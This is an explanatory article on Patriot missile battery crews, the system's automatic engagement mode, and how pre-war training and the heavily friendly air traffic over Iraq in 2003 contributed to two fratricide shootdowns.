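# Patriot Crew Training and the Aircraft and Missiles Crews Faced over Iraq in 2003

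## The Patriot battery, its crew and its automatic mode

Patriot, in service since the 1980s, is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel early in flight and then fall towards the target along a predictable arc. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The military calls this fratricide. Training was one of the issues raised afterwards, because the Army had prepared its crews for missile attack while almost everything in the air over Iraq was friendly. The extent to which better training could have helped depends on what the crew does during an engagement and how much the computer does on its own.

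### The battery and who sits where

The basic fighting unit is the battery, which official reports also call a fire unit. It consists of one radar, one engagement control station, a generator truck, a set of radio masts and up to eight launchers. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the strength of a battery at about 90 soldiers. Few of them take part in an engagement. The radar is a flat panel on a trailer. The computer steers its beam electronically across one sector of the sky, without rotating the panel. The same panel searches for targets, follows them and guides the battery's missiles. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck, is the only part of the battery with people in it during battle.

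Inside, the tactical control officer and an enlisted soldier, the tactical control assistant, sit at display consoles, while a third soldier looks after the radios. According to CSIS, the assistant carries out the launch commands, and the officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement. An older U.S. Army field manual, *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), assigns the operator at one console to start and monitor engagements and the operator at the other to make sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

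The crew works with tracks, which are objects that the radar is following. Each track appears as a symbol on a screen. An operator can move a cursor to a symbol to call up the object's altitude, speed or past flight path, and can order a radio query to find out whether it is friendly.

A battalion has several batteries, normally six according to the 1987 manual. It runs its part of the air battle from a similar shelter, the Information and Coordination Central. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a later manual, the shelter's two consoles are for the tactical director and the tactical director assistant. The centre has no radar. It merges the tracks its batteries report, settles disagreements about which aircraft are friendly, and passes on orders from higher headquarters. Above the battalion, the Air Force has operational control of Patriot units. A battery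 that loses its data link can keep fighting with voice radio alone, or with no contact at all if that fails too.

### One track, from detection to launch

The U.S. Army's 1987 manual breaks an engagement into nine events, from search to kill assessment. Its detailed rules concern aircraft, which were then the only targets Patriot could shoot down. When an aircraft enters the radar's sector, the computer detects it, establishes a stable track and reports the track to the battalion. The battalion's coordination centre compares this track with tracks from other batteries and, if one matches, sends back any identity and history the aircraft already has.

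Each track is then classified and identified, two judgments that are easy to confuse. Classification is the system's judgment of whether the track is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Identification is the judgment of whether the track is friendly, hostile or unknown.

The battery identifies aircraft partly through IFF (identification friend or foe). It sends a coded radio query, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. There are several kinds of query, including unencrypted Mode 1 and encrypted Mode 4, whose replies an enemy cannot easily fake. When the battery receives a valid Mode 4 reply, the software immediately labels the track a "true friend", even if an operator or a higher headquarters had labelled it something else. An enemy aircraft will not reply,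 but neither will a friendly one with a broken transponder or the wrong code, so the lack of a reply does not establish which it is.

If an aircraft gives no valid Mode 4 reply, the computer scores its track with points. Before the battle the crew enters corridors for safe passage, zones from which friends or enemies are likely to come, prohibited and restricted areas, and a speed that counts in an aircraft's favour. A track gains points for meeting the friendly criteria and loses them for breaking the rules. It may also lose points for jamming the radar or appearing suddenly. The computer adds up the score every few seconds and assigns an identity. It uses one of three fixed sets of point values, for peacetime, heightened alert or war. The scheme can only be as good as the corridors and zones entered. Under the manual, units should set these so that a friendly aircraft can comply with enough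 of them to score as a friend.

The weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets, then determines whether the battery may fire. Under "weapons hold" a battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at tracks identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as a friend. In automatic mode, the system can fire without an order from the crew. Under the 1987 rules for aircraft, this mode follows the pattern below.

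| Identity of the track | Weapons hold | Weapons tight | Weapons free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | No automatic launch | No automatic launch | No automatic launch |
| Unknown | No automatic launch | No automatic launch | Automatic launch possible |
| Hostile | No automatic launch | Automatic launch possible | Automatic launch possible |

Under weapons hold, an operator can still fire manually at a track labeled hostile. To fire at a track labeled friendly, the operator must first relabel it as hostile.

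Next the computer works out whether the track threatens anything on the crew's list of defended places, and how urgently. The central quantity is the time left to launch:

time left = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If the result is zero, an interceptor fired now would just meet the target at the edge of the defended area. The crew gets an alert the first time the result drops below ten seconds. The battery itself counts as a defended place only if someone has put it on the list. The Army advised listing it at the highest priority in use.

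Qualifying tracks go into a queue, with the most urgent near the top. The computer recalculates the queue every second, but the order on the assistant's screen does not change until the assistant presses a button to refresh it. A blinking track number means the displayed order is out of date.

### Semi-automatic and automatic

Up to this point, the crew's work is much the same whichever engagement mode the battery is in. Identification has a separate switch, and in 1987 the U.S. Army preferred to leave that on automatic also, reasoning that the computer identified tracks faster and more consistently than people did. The operators were to monitor the results and spend their time on unusual cases, such as a track that the computer has labelled hostile or unknown but that replies to Mode 3, another unencrypted query. According to the manual, a person may have to mark such a track as a friend.

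The engagement modes differ in how a launch is triggered. In semi-automatic mode the computer recommends targets, and the assistant must press the engage button to fire at each one, normally in the order of the queue. In automatic mode the computer works through the queue itself, and the number beside each track is a countdown to launch. The crew can set a review period of zero to thirty seconds before an automatic launch. At zero there is no built-in pause. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous except for the final launch decision, which a human must make. That is true of semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer launches unless a human interrupts.

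John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, regards the switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode as a change in the kind of work, not just its amount. The operator is part of the control loop in semi-automatic mode, but automatic mode changes the job to supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening when it errs. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

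The Army's manuals list more ways to intervene than that might suggest. An operator can relabel a track as a friend, which takes it out of the queue, or change the weapons control status. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual also describes three override buttons for individual targets:

- "Engage hold" blocks an automatic launch against the target.
- "Cease fire" stops the engagement but leaves any missile already in the air to fly on.
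- "Hold fire" also sends a destruct command to missiles in flight towards that target.

The crew can still save an aircraft after a launch. They can also switch the launchers from "operate" to "standby", which keeps them from firing even when the battery is in automatic mode. Turning off the radar, the crudest remedy, destroys the battery's missiles in flight, but it also wipes every track from the screen and leaves the place the battery was defending unprotected.

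These controls are consistent with Hawley's complaint. Nearly all of them are ways to veto the computer's decision, which helps only if someone notices within the seconds available that the computer is wrong. None of them indicates which track the crew should recheck.

### Why ballistic missiles need the computer

A Patriot crew has much less time to respond to a missile than to an aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's modified Scud missiles came down at about six times the speed of sound, and the Patriot radar detected them only in the last minutes of flight. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of that war, reports that the computer fired less than a minute before impact, launching interceptors less than two seconds apart.

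The formula for the time left gives very different results for aircraft and missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that a target is 60 kilometres from a defended airfield and an interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach the airfield's edge. A jet flying at 250 metres a second arrives in 240 seconds, which leaves 225 seconds in which to launch. A missile falling at two kilometres a second arrives in 30 seconds, which leaves 15. In that time a crew can perhaps confirm what the computer proposes, but it can hardly identify the target, choose the moment and fire by hand. If several missiles arrive together, the crew cannot even confirm each proposal. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for direct human control.

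Aircraft are slower than ballistic missiles, and crews can learn more about them. An aircraft can answer an IFF query, follow a corridor or turn away, and other radars may have tracked its takeoff. The chain of command is also longer. The battalion's software assigns targets to batteries only when the targets are not ballistic missiles, whereas a battery can find and destroy a ballistic missile without outside help. Someone is more likely to catch a mistake about an aircraft, and there is more need to, since many aircraft are friendly and a missile diving on a defended port almost never is.

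All this makes a good case for automation against ballistic missiles. The case is weaker in practice because crews respond to tracks that the system has classified as ballistic missiles, and the classification can be wrong. When it is, the short deadline is wrong too, and the crew rushes to meet a threat that does not exist.

### From shooting at aircraft to shooting at missiles

The Army activated its first Patriot battalion in 1982. When units in Europe received the system in 1985, it could still shoot down only aircraft, including helicopters, but it already had an automatic mode. Hawley once asked a systems engineer at the prime contractor where the logic for that mode had come from, and the engineer replied that the company had adapted it from Safeguard. Safeguard was the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, and the United States deployed it briefly in the 1970s.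 It was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and its computer ran most of the battle once a human had given the go-ahead.

This account rests on one remark in conversation, which Hawley published decades later, and not on design records. But it would explain why a weapon for use against aircraft had a mode better suited to incoming warheads. At the edge of space there is little traffic to confuse with a warhead, and in a nuclear war commanders would tolerate many errors. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart.

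In the late 1970s and early 1980s, some in the Army wanted automatic to be the normal operating mode. Hawley took part in the studies of the time, which supported the opposite view for conventional air threats because the algorithms were too "brittle": they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. Hawley recalls that when Patriot was first fielded, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual is less strict and leaves the choice to each unit's standing procedures.

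In 1988 the first units received PAC-1, a software upgrade that gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. PAC-2 followed with a better fuze and a warhead with heavier fragments. According to *The Patriot Air Defense System*, only three PAC-2 missiles existed when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. All three were being used for testing, and the Army flew them to Saudi Arabia with "experimental" still stencilled on their sides. By the end of the war in early 1991, crews had fired 158 PAC-2s at Scuds. They fought no comparable battle against Iraqi aircraft. The Army had found a use for automatic mode and came home inclined to rely on it.

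Further upgrades in the 1990s continued Patriot's shift toward missile defense, which became its main role, although it could still shoot down aircraft. The PAC-3 interceptor, which crews first used in combat in 2003, destroys its target by hitting it directly and carries its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight. It is smaller than the PAC-2, so a launcher can hold sixteen PAC-3s instead of four PAC-2s.

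In 2003, Patriot's orders were to defend against ballistic missiles, and it had no assigned air defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The batteries operated largely automatically, which the board thought suitable for heavy missile attacks.

The self-defence rule was awkward because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft. A crew guarding against them has to watch the same air through which friendly aircraft are flying, and a battery that waits too long may lose its radar. Without an air defence role, a battery had no reason to fire at an aircraft as such, but friendly pilots were still in danger because the software might classify their aircraft, or a spurious track near it, as a missile. Both shootdowns began in that way. Training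 crews for missile attack matched their assigned mission but not the traffic, in which nine ballistic missiles came in among some 41,000 coalition sorties.

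## What was in the sky: nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board set nine engagements of ballistic missiles against some 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days, and called this a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The exact division comes out a little higher:

41,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 4,560 sorties for each missile engaged

That ratio compares flights with engagements, but crews saw tracks on their screens, not the ratio. One flight can appear as a track at several batteries, or twice at the same battery if the aircraft returns by the same route. The track mix, meaning the proportions of friendly, hostile and false tracks a crew sees, also depends on what else Iraq launched and how often the radar showed missiles that did not exist.

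### Friendly traffic

The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary compiled by the air commander's staff and dated 30 April, gives 41,404 sorties in the 720 hours from 19 March to 18 April. That is an average of about 58 take-offs an hour. Fighters flew 20,228 sorties, tankers 9,064 and transports 7,676. Bombers, surveillance aircraft and others flew the rest. A fighter descending quickly towards its base looks more like an incoming missile than a tanker circling at a steady height does, so the flights most at risk of being mistaken for missiles probably numbered closer to 20,000 than 41,000.

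In other respects the total is too low, because it leaves out special operations flights, Army helicopters and what the staff called "coalition sovereignty flights", presumably patrols by allies over their own territory. It also leaves out the 802 Tomahawks and 153 bomber-launched cruise missiles that coalition forces fired. Satellites detected 48 launches of ATACMS, the US Army's own short-range ballistic missile, so even among ballistic missiles, friendly launches outnumbered Iraqi ones.

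To keep all this traffic apart, the air staff managed an estimated 1,200 airspace control measures a day, such as routes and restricted zones, and changed the airspace order about twelve times a day. A battery still using an old order could rate an aircraft as less likely to be friendly even though its pilot was following the new one.

Sources disagree about how many Patriot batteries were in place. The Board counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four coalition nations, which it rounded to 60. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 41 active-duty American batteries and 13 coalition ones, in eight countries, or 54 in total. The American figures nearly match, but the coalition figures differ by nine, and neither body explains its count. Perhaps the Board included allied batteries that were guarding their own countries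 anyway, and the Army did not.

The difference hardly affects the Board's main use of the number, which was to estimate how many chances there were for a mistake. If every battery had seen every sortie once, the total would have been

41,000 sorties × 60 batteries = 2.46 million encounters

or 2.2 million with the Army's 54 batteries. The Board put the possible observations "in the millions". That is close to the ceiling, and the real number must have been far lower, since the batteries stood hundreds of kilometres apart and each radar covered only one sector. But suppose that only a tenth of those encounters took place, and that the system and its crew made a fatal mistake in one encounter out of 100,000. The expected result is still two or three aircraft shot down, about what happened. A failure rate that would look superb in a test was not good enough for this much traffic.

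### What Iraq launched

The U.S. Army reports that Patriot crews destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. The Board accepted eight of these as successes and judged the ninth a probable success.

The number Iraq launched is less certain. In April 2003, a spokeswoman for US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, told Arms Control Today that crews had let another six missiles go because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). That makes at least 15. The U.S. Air Force summary lists 19 surface-to-surface launches and, separately, 26 missile launches detected from space. The Army command in charge of the Patriots later counted at least 23, including cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Of the 14 that no Patriot engaged, four were out of range and one exploded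 soon after launch. The command didn't explicitly say why the other nine weren't engaged, but implied that at least three were heading somewhere harmless.

Counting all 23 missiles as hostile lowers the ratio to about 1,800 sorties per missile, which still means that almost everything in the sky was friendly.

Iraq fired no Scuds this time. It used the shorter-range Ababil-100, Al Samoud and FROG-7. The FROG-7 was in some ways the hardest to deal with, since a crew had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage it. There were nine engagements among 54 to 62 batteries, so most batteries never fired at a missile during the war. Over the 30 days, the batteries together averaged one engagement every 80 hours, and coalition aircraft flew about 4,600 sorties in that time.

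Cruise missiles fly low under power for the whole journey, and they can look like aircraft on radar. *Patriots* summarises a report by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, which describes two Seersucker cruise missiles. One came down outside Camp Commando in Kuwait on 20 March and the other just offshore from a Kuwait City shopping mall on 29 March, and together they caused two minor injuries. Central Command's spokeswoman mentioned only one cruise missile, while the Arms Control Association refers to several attacks. Patriot batteries did not shoot down any of the cruise missiles.

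Geometry explains much of that. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, assumed that the batteries searched no lower than three degrees above the horizon. Under that assumption, a missile at 500 feet stays hidden until it is about three kilometres away, while the radar has a line of sight to an aircraft at 30,000 feet from well over 100 kilometres. The radar therefore covered the coalition's high-altitude traffic much better than Iraq's low-flying missiles, so friendly aircraft made up an even larger share of what appeared on the screen.

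### Iraqi aircraft and anti-radiation missiles

No Iraqi aircraft flew against the invasion. On 26 March, US Air Force Secretary James Roche told senators that Iraq's air force had not flown one sortie against the coalition (Elliott, *Roche, Jumper give Senate war update*). *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?* (Haulman, 2015) found that this remained true to the end of the invasion. Haulman, a US Air Force historian, attributes it partly to a deliberate choice by Iraq's leaders, who thought fighting in the air was hopeless, and partly to wrecked radar stations and cratered runways.

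Planners could not have been certain of this beforehand. The U.S. Air Force summary put Iraq's strength at about 325 combat aircraft. Haulman, using a commercial directory from 2002, counts 135. Cordesman (2003), writing in *Iraq War Note* on 31 March, twelve days into the war, gives 316, of which perhaps half could fly. He also mentions, as pure speculation, that Iraq might be saving them for one last near-suicidal attack on the coalition around Baghdad.

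These aircraft matter because they would probably have carried any Iraqi anti-radiation missiles. Iraq probably owned some. Cordesman's list of its air-to-surface weapons includes the AS-37, the radar-homing version of the Martel missile, and an "AS-11", which may be a Soviet radar-homing missile or an older French wire-guided one with nearly the same name. None of the official tallies of Iraqi launches includes an anti-radiation missile, and a launch seems very unlikely because every Iraqi aircraft was on the ground.

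The real anti-radiation missiles over Iraq were American. Coalition aircraft fired 408 of a type called HARM. In one incident, an F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi missile site and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. A Patriot screen could therefore have shown a real anti-radiation missile during the war, but the symbol was always false as a sign of Iraqi attack.

Patriot's software took no account of how unlikely Iraq was to attack with anti-radiation missiles. According to the UK government's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the software's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq never used an anti-radiation missile, so only friendly aircraft or missiles were left to meet the criteria. Broad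 criteria are a reasonable precaution when the enemy might have any type of missile.

### Missiles that were not there

Crews also saw false missile tracks on their radars. Most of the public evidence comes from Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery. In an interview quoted in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Riggs describes "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles, some of which were American aircraft and some of which did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes his finding that such tracks appeared on battery radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion, and that soldiers tried to check them with other batteries over malfunctioning cell phones.

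On the third day of the war, some twelve hours before the loss of the Tornado, a battery in automatic mode launched a missile at one of these false tracks before its crew could stop it, according to logs of the air battle that Riggs obtained. Space Command later established that there had been no real target, but too late to stop the launch. Satellites can help with such checks because they can detect the heat of a rocket launch, but their detections can be misread. *False Alarms and False Targets*, a U.S. Department of Defense study of the 1991 war, examined 60 missile alarms with no attack behind them and attributed most to misread satellite detections.

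The usual count of nine missiles and two aircraft omits this shot. Adding it gives twelve engagements, three of them mistaken. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* also gives three out of twelve, but describes all three as attacks on friendly targets, which is wrong if it means aircraft. The Board lists three fratricide incidents involving Patriot, but in the third the F-16 was the one shooting. There may also have been other launches, since the Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests at least fifteen volleys. Crews may have fired several volleys at the same missile, so the title is no proof of further mistakes.

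Postol, a professor at MIT, proposed a mechanism for the false tracks. Suppose two Patriot radars of the same type, working in the same mode, both illuminate one aircraft. The first radar receives its own echo and, slightly later, an echo of the second radar's pulse. It cannot tell the two apart, so it reads the late arrival as a second object farther away. Radar measures distance by timing a pulse out and back, which means that the error is half the extra distance the signal appears to have travelled:

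range error = ½ × (speed of light × delay between the pulses + difference in path length)

A delay of a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 30 kilometres of travel, so if the paths are equally long, the ghost appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft along the same line. Because the radar points upwards, the ghost is also higher than the aircraft. An aircraft nine kilometres up and 30 kilometres away would produce a ghost at an altitude of 13.5 kilometres. As the aircraft moves, the ghost's speed and rate of descent come close to those of an Al Samoud for certain altitudes and distances between radars.

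Postol called this an informed guess. It fits the Army command's postwar report of "cluttered cyberspace", in which signals from the mass of equipment interfered with one another and confused radars. If the guess is right, false missile tracks should have become more common as the coalition brought in more batteries and aircraft, whatever Iraq did, and a lone battery on a quiet range would hardly ever have seen one.

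Patriot batteries in the theatre saw a great deal between them, but each relied mostly on its own experience. Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from the Army's air defence school, noted that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about the anomalies they saw. A crew seeing a false track for the first time therefore had no easy way of learning that another crew had already seen the same thing.

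If "hundreds" means at least 200, then nine real missiles were about 4% of the missile tracks. That figure is very rough because it rests on one reporter's count, some of the false tracks came before the war, and several batteries may have seen the same real missile.

### How far a missile alarm could be trusted

The base rate is the share of tracks of a given kind that really are hostile, before any other evidence about the track. Among nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, it is about 0.02%. An alarm, meaning a track that the system classifies as an attacking missile, is much stronger evidence than that. How much stronger depends on how often the system mistakes a friendly flight for a missile. If all nine real missiles raise an alarm, then

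friendly share of alarms = (sorties × error rate) ÷ (sorties × error rate + 9)

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. At that error rate, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft produce eleven alarms, of which 18% are false. If the system instead mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, there would be 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of alarms would be false. False alarms outnumber real ones when the error rate exceeds one in about 4,560 sorties, which is the ratio of missiles to sorties.

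The table compares these results with a drill in which the crew meets nine hostile tracks and nine friendly ones.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Friendly alarms in the war | Friendly share of alarms in the war | Friendly share of alarms in the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 4,560 | 9 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 0.1% |

The 18% is based only on shots fired, so it understates how often the system misclassified aircraft. It leaves out any friendly flight that appeared as a missile but was not fired on, and Riggs's account suggests there were such cases. The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. The true rate is not public, and ghost tracks would cause additional alarms.

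The 18% also combines two kinds of alarm that deserved different amounts of trust. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. It mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile in a case that involved a false missile track. Excluding the launch at the spurious track, one in ten shots at supposed ballistic missiles was at a friendly aircraft. The only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile was also at a friendly aircraft. Iraq had no real anti-radiation missiles in the air, so any alarm about one would have been false, even from an extremely accurate classifier.

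The same equipment looks almost perfect in the drill. At an error rate of one in 1,000, nine friendly tracks produce 0.009 false alarms per run. A crew would therefore see a friendly aircraft appear as a missile about once in 110 runs, during which it would also see some 1,000 real missiles.

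## What Patriot crews were trained to do before the war

The drill with nine hostile and nine friendly tracks was only an illustration. There seems to be no public count of the tracks in a real training scenario from 2002, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how close the drill comes to one. The Army's full inquiry into the shootdowns remains classified. The most detailed public descriptions of Patriot training date from 2006 to 2008, when the Army was already responding to the losses. Patriot units were using the same certification levels in 2003, so the general structure in these descriptions probably applies to the pre-war years, but some details may be newer.

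### School and the first months in a unit

A new operator took a school course and then trained on the job in a battery. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, estimated how long this took by talking to people who knew the system well. Enlisted soldiers took a 19-week course in operating and maintaining the equipment. More than half of it covered maintenance, which left at most about nine weeks for air battle operations, the Army's term for following, identifying and engaging tracks. A soldier could then qualify as a tactical control assistant after as little as four months in a unit. Officers spent about four months on Patriot during their basic course and could qualify as tactical control officers after another four in a unit.

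Officially, soldiers left school having passed the first four of the Army's twelve "gunnery tables", which are groups of tasks in rising order of difficulty. Unit trainers generally doubted that new soldiers were that good and had the same doubts about new officers, according to Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*. Hawley and Mares did not say whether the trainers were right, but they advised units to go over the basics again, especially if the course had ended a month or more earlier.

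### Certification

The unit was responsible for the remaining tables. Hawley and Mares describe the programme of one battalion, the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, which set these deadlines:

| Tables | What they train | Deadline after arriving in the unit | Difficulty of the final scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–IV | Individual skills | 90 days | Level 5 |
| V–VIII | Working as a crew | 180 days | Level 11 |
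| IX–XII | Advanced crew skills | 270 days | Level 16 |

The difficulty levels come from an Army library of scenarios graded from 1 to 17. *Missile Defense Certification* (Biggs 2008), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, explains how the Army's 2004 gunnery manual used them. Crews took formal examinations on Table VIII, the entry-level standard, and Table XII. They had to pass Table VIII again every 180 days until they passed Table XII, which they then repeated every year.

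In Table VIII, soldiers had to pack up the battery, move it, set it up again and start its computers before they fought a simulated air battle. A battery also had to keep at least fourteen crews and teams certified. Only two of those worked in the engagement control station, where crews judged tracks. The others ran the launchers, radar, generators, radio masts and command post, reloaded missiles or scouted new positions.

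Biggs reproduces a sample of the card evaluators use to score a control station crew. The first part covers setting up and starting the station, in 47 numbered steps. It is worth 100 points, and a crew needs 70 to pass. For Table VIII, the crew has 45 minutes to get the station ready to engage a target. A crew that misses the deadline loses 31 points, so it fails even if it does everything else perfectly.

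The air battle is worth 200 points, with a pass mark of 140. The evaluator takes off three points for a step done wrongly and six for a step left out. Each hostile missile or aircraft that gets through to a defended place because of a crew error costs 30 points, and each friendly aircraft that the crew engages in error costs 61. For a crew that makes no other mistakes, this gives:

one friendly aircraft engaged: 200 − 61 = 139, a fail

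two hostile missiles let through: 200 − (2 × 30) = 140, a pass

By this scoring, fratricide was the worst mistake a crew could make. The Army may have added the penalty because of the 2003 shootdowns, so pre-war crews may not have faced it. It also applied only when the engagement was "due to a crew error". If the computer showed a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew followed every procedure before firing, the evaluator might not have deducted anything. British investigators later concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with its rules of engagement.

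### Simulators and exercises

Crews could practise on two kinds of simulator. The Patriot Conduct of Fire Trainer has replicas of the consoles in the control station and the battalion's coordination centre, and runs the same software as the real consoles. The embedded trainer is a program built into the battery's own equipment that lets a crew fight a simulated battle at its usual consoles.

Both were well suited to practising procedures but less suited to teaching crews about errors in the system, because a simulator shows a false track only if someone has put one in the scenario. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1986 argument by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen that nobody can simulate a fault nobody knows about. If Postol was right that the false missiles came from Patriot radars interfering with one another, this was such a fault, and a scenario writer in 2002 would have had little reason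 to include it. The Defense Science Board later asked for simulators that could present confusing scenarios with surprises, which suggests that the existing ones did this poorly or not at all.

The way units used scenarios also limited what crews learned from them. Hawley and colleagues watched Patriot training in 2004 and found much of it close to "free play", in which crews ran through a scenario without an expert to explain their mistakes. They estimated that a scenario lost its training value after about three uses with the same people, because by then the crew recognised it and acted on what they knew was coming.

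Crews might have trained in more crowded airspace during larger exercises, but the public accounts of those exercises are mostly about missiles. In January 2003, American Patriot units trained in Israel alongside Israeli Patriots and the Arrow, a missile defence system that the two countries had jointly developed. The aim was to find out how the systems could work together. According to Stars and Stripes' *Their work done, some Patriot missile crews head home*, the exercise became a rehearsal for the wartime deployment, in which the American task force helped to defend Tel Aviv. In a short history of the command that ran the Patriots, the U.S. Army attributes the command's nine successful intercepts in 2003 to six years of exercises around the world.

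In a less flattering information paper, written for the Army's air defence school in September 2003, Douglas reported that units in the theatre had worked out "on the fly" how to fit their defences together with those of other Patriot battalions, allied batteries and other weapons. The school was looking for ways to take a bigger part in joint exercises, which involve more than one of the armed services. Years of exercises had evidently not prepared Patriot units for everything else that would be using the same airspace.

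### Missiles, aircraft and false alarms

The evidence that training centred on ballistic missiles is weaker than one might expect from the Patriot's mission in 2003. The U.S. Army warned commanders in its 1997 manual for Patriot units that most hostile regional powers had large numbers of aeroplanes and helicopters as well as ballistic missiles, and told them to plan for both. The training scenarios that Biggs describes also included both. At the intermediate levels used for Table VIII, a scenario lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included hostile aircraft, ballistic missile raids and equipment breakdowns. Many steps on the scoring card apply only to aircraft.

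Patriot training may have paid too much attention to attacks by aircraft. The Army builds its courses on an analysis of the tasks that make up a job. Hawley and colleagues warn that when a job changes, course designers are tempted to update the old analysis because a new one is slow and expensive. They cite the use of Patriot against ballistic missiles as a change that calls for a new analysis. They do not say when the Army had last done one for Patriot, but an analysis left over from the 1980s would have described a weapon for shooting down aircraft.

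Friendly aircraft had some place in training. The card requires the officer to let them carry out their missions, and the 61-point penalty would make no sense without them. But Biggs does not say how many there were, and he does not include them or false tracks in his list of what the scenarios contained. He also reproduces the Army's fourteen general measures from 2003 for judging an air defence engagement. None counts friendly aircraft shot down. One covers friendly casualties, but only those that enemy aircraft cause. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the unit kept to its rules of engagement.

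The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, contains the clearest public finding about the content of pre-war training. It describes the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The inquiry board listed this training among the factors that contributed to the loss of the aircraft, along with a firing doctrine that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

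This finding concerns one crew and comes from the board's inquiry into the loss of one aircraft. Even so, it fits the rest of the evidence better than the idea that crews trained only for ballistic missiles. The sources support the broader view that crews trained to deal with missile and aircraft attacks but had little practice in recognising when an apparent attack was not real.

The lack of training on Iraq also left crews badly placed to notice when the software was wrong. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were as generic as the crews' training, so both were based on roughly the same picture of the threat. A crew that knew which of these missiles Iraq owned, and which aircraft would have to carry them, might have had grounds to question what the computer displayed.

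### How a crew could pass every step and lose the air battle

The US Army's board of inquiry was harsher than the British one. According to Hawley and colleagues, it criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment" and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Hawley and colleagues agreed with the board and wanted the Army to change its training, and the evidence behind the board's criticisms is not public.

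Hawley and Mares identify the "limited standard" as Table VIII. People they interviewed in the air defence community called that certificate a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares themselves called a crew that had just earned it a novice crew, one that could cope when things were what they appeared to be. Douglas likewise wrote that Patriot units had limited their ability to carry out their assigned missions by concentrating on Table VIII. The British description of the crew as fully trained is consistent with these accounts, because a crew could fully meet an Army standard that was too low.

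The board objected to how the Army taught crews to fight an air battle. Setting up a battery follows a fixed sequence, with rules for what to do if something fails. An evaluator can watch and time each step, and a crew that gets every step right has done the job. An air battle has no fixed order, because the crew's next step depends on what it thinks is happening, and more than one course of action can lead to the same good result. Hawley and colleagues argue that a trainee could meet every task standard in turn and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

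The scoring card helps explain how this could happen. It lists "De-conflicts and verifies the identity of all targets", the hardest part of a crew's job over Iraq, as one item among many. Leaving it out apparently loses a crew six points, the same as failing to turn a radio antenna. A crew could leave out ten such steps and still reach 140, provided that no friendly aircraft in the scenario was harmed as a result.

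Suppose a track appears as an anti-radiation missile diving towards the battery. The crew sends an IFF query, gets no answer, confirms that the rules allow it to fire in self-defence, fires, and reports the result. It has done each step correctly, but whether it should have fired depends on facts not on the card, such as whether Iraq has any aircraft in the air that could have launched the missile, or whether a friendly flight is due to land nearby.

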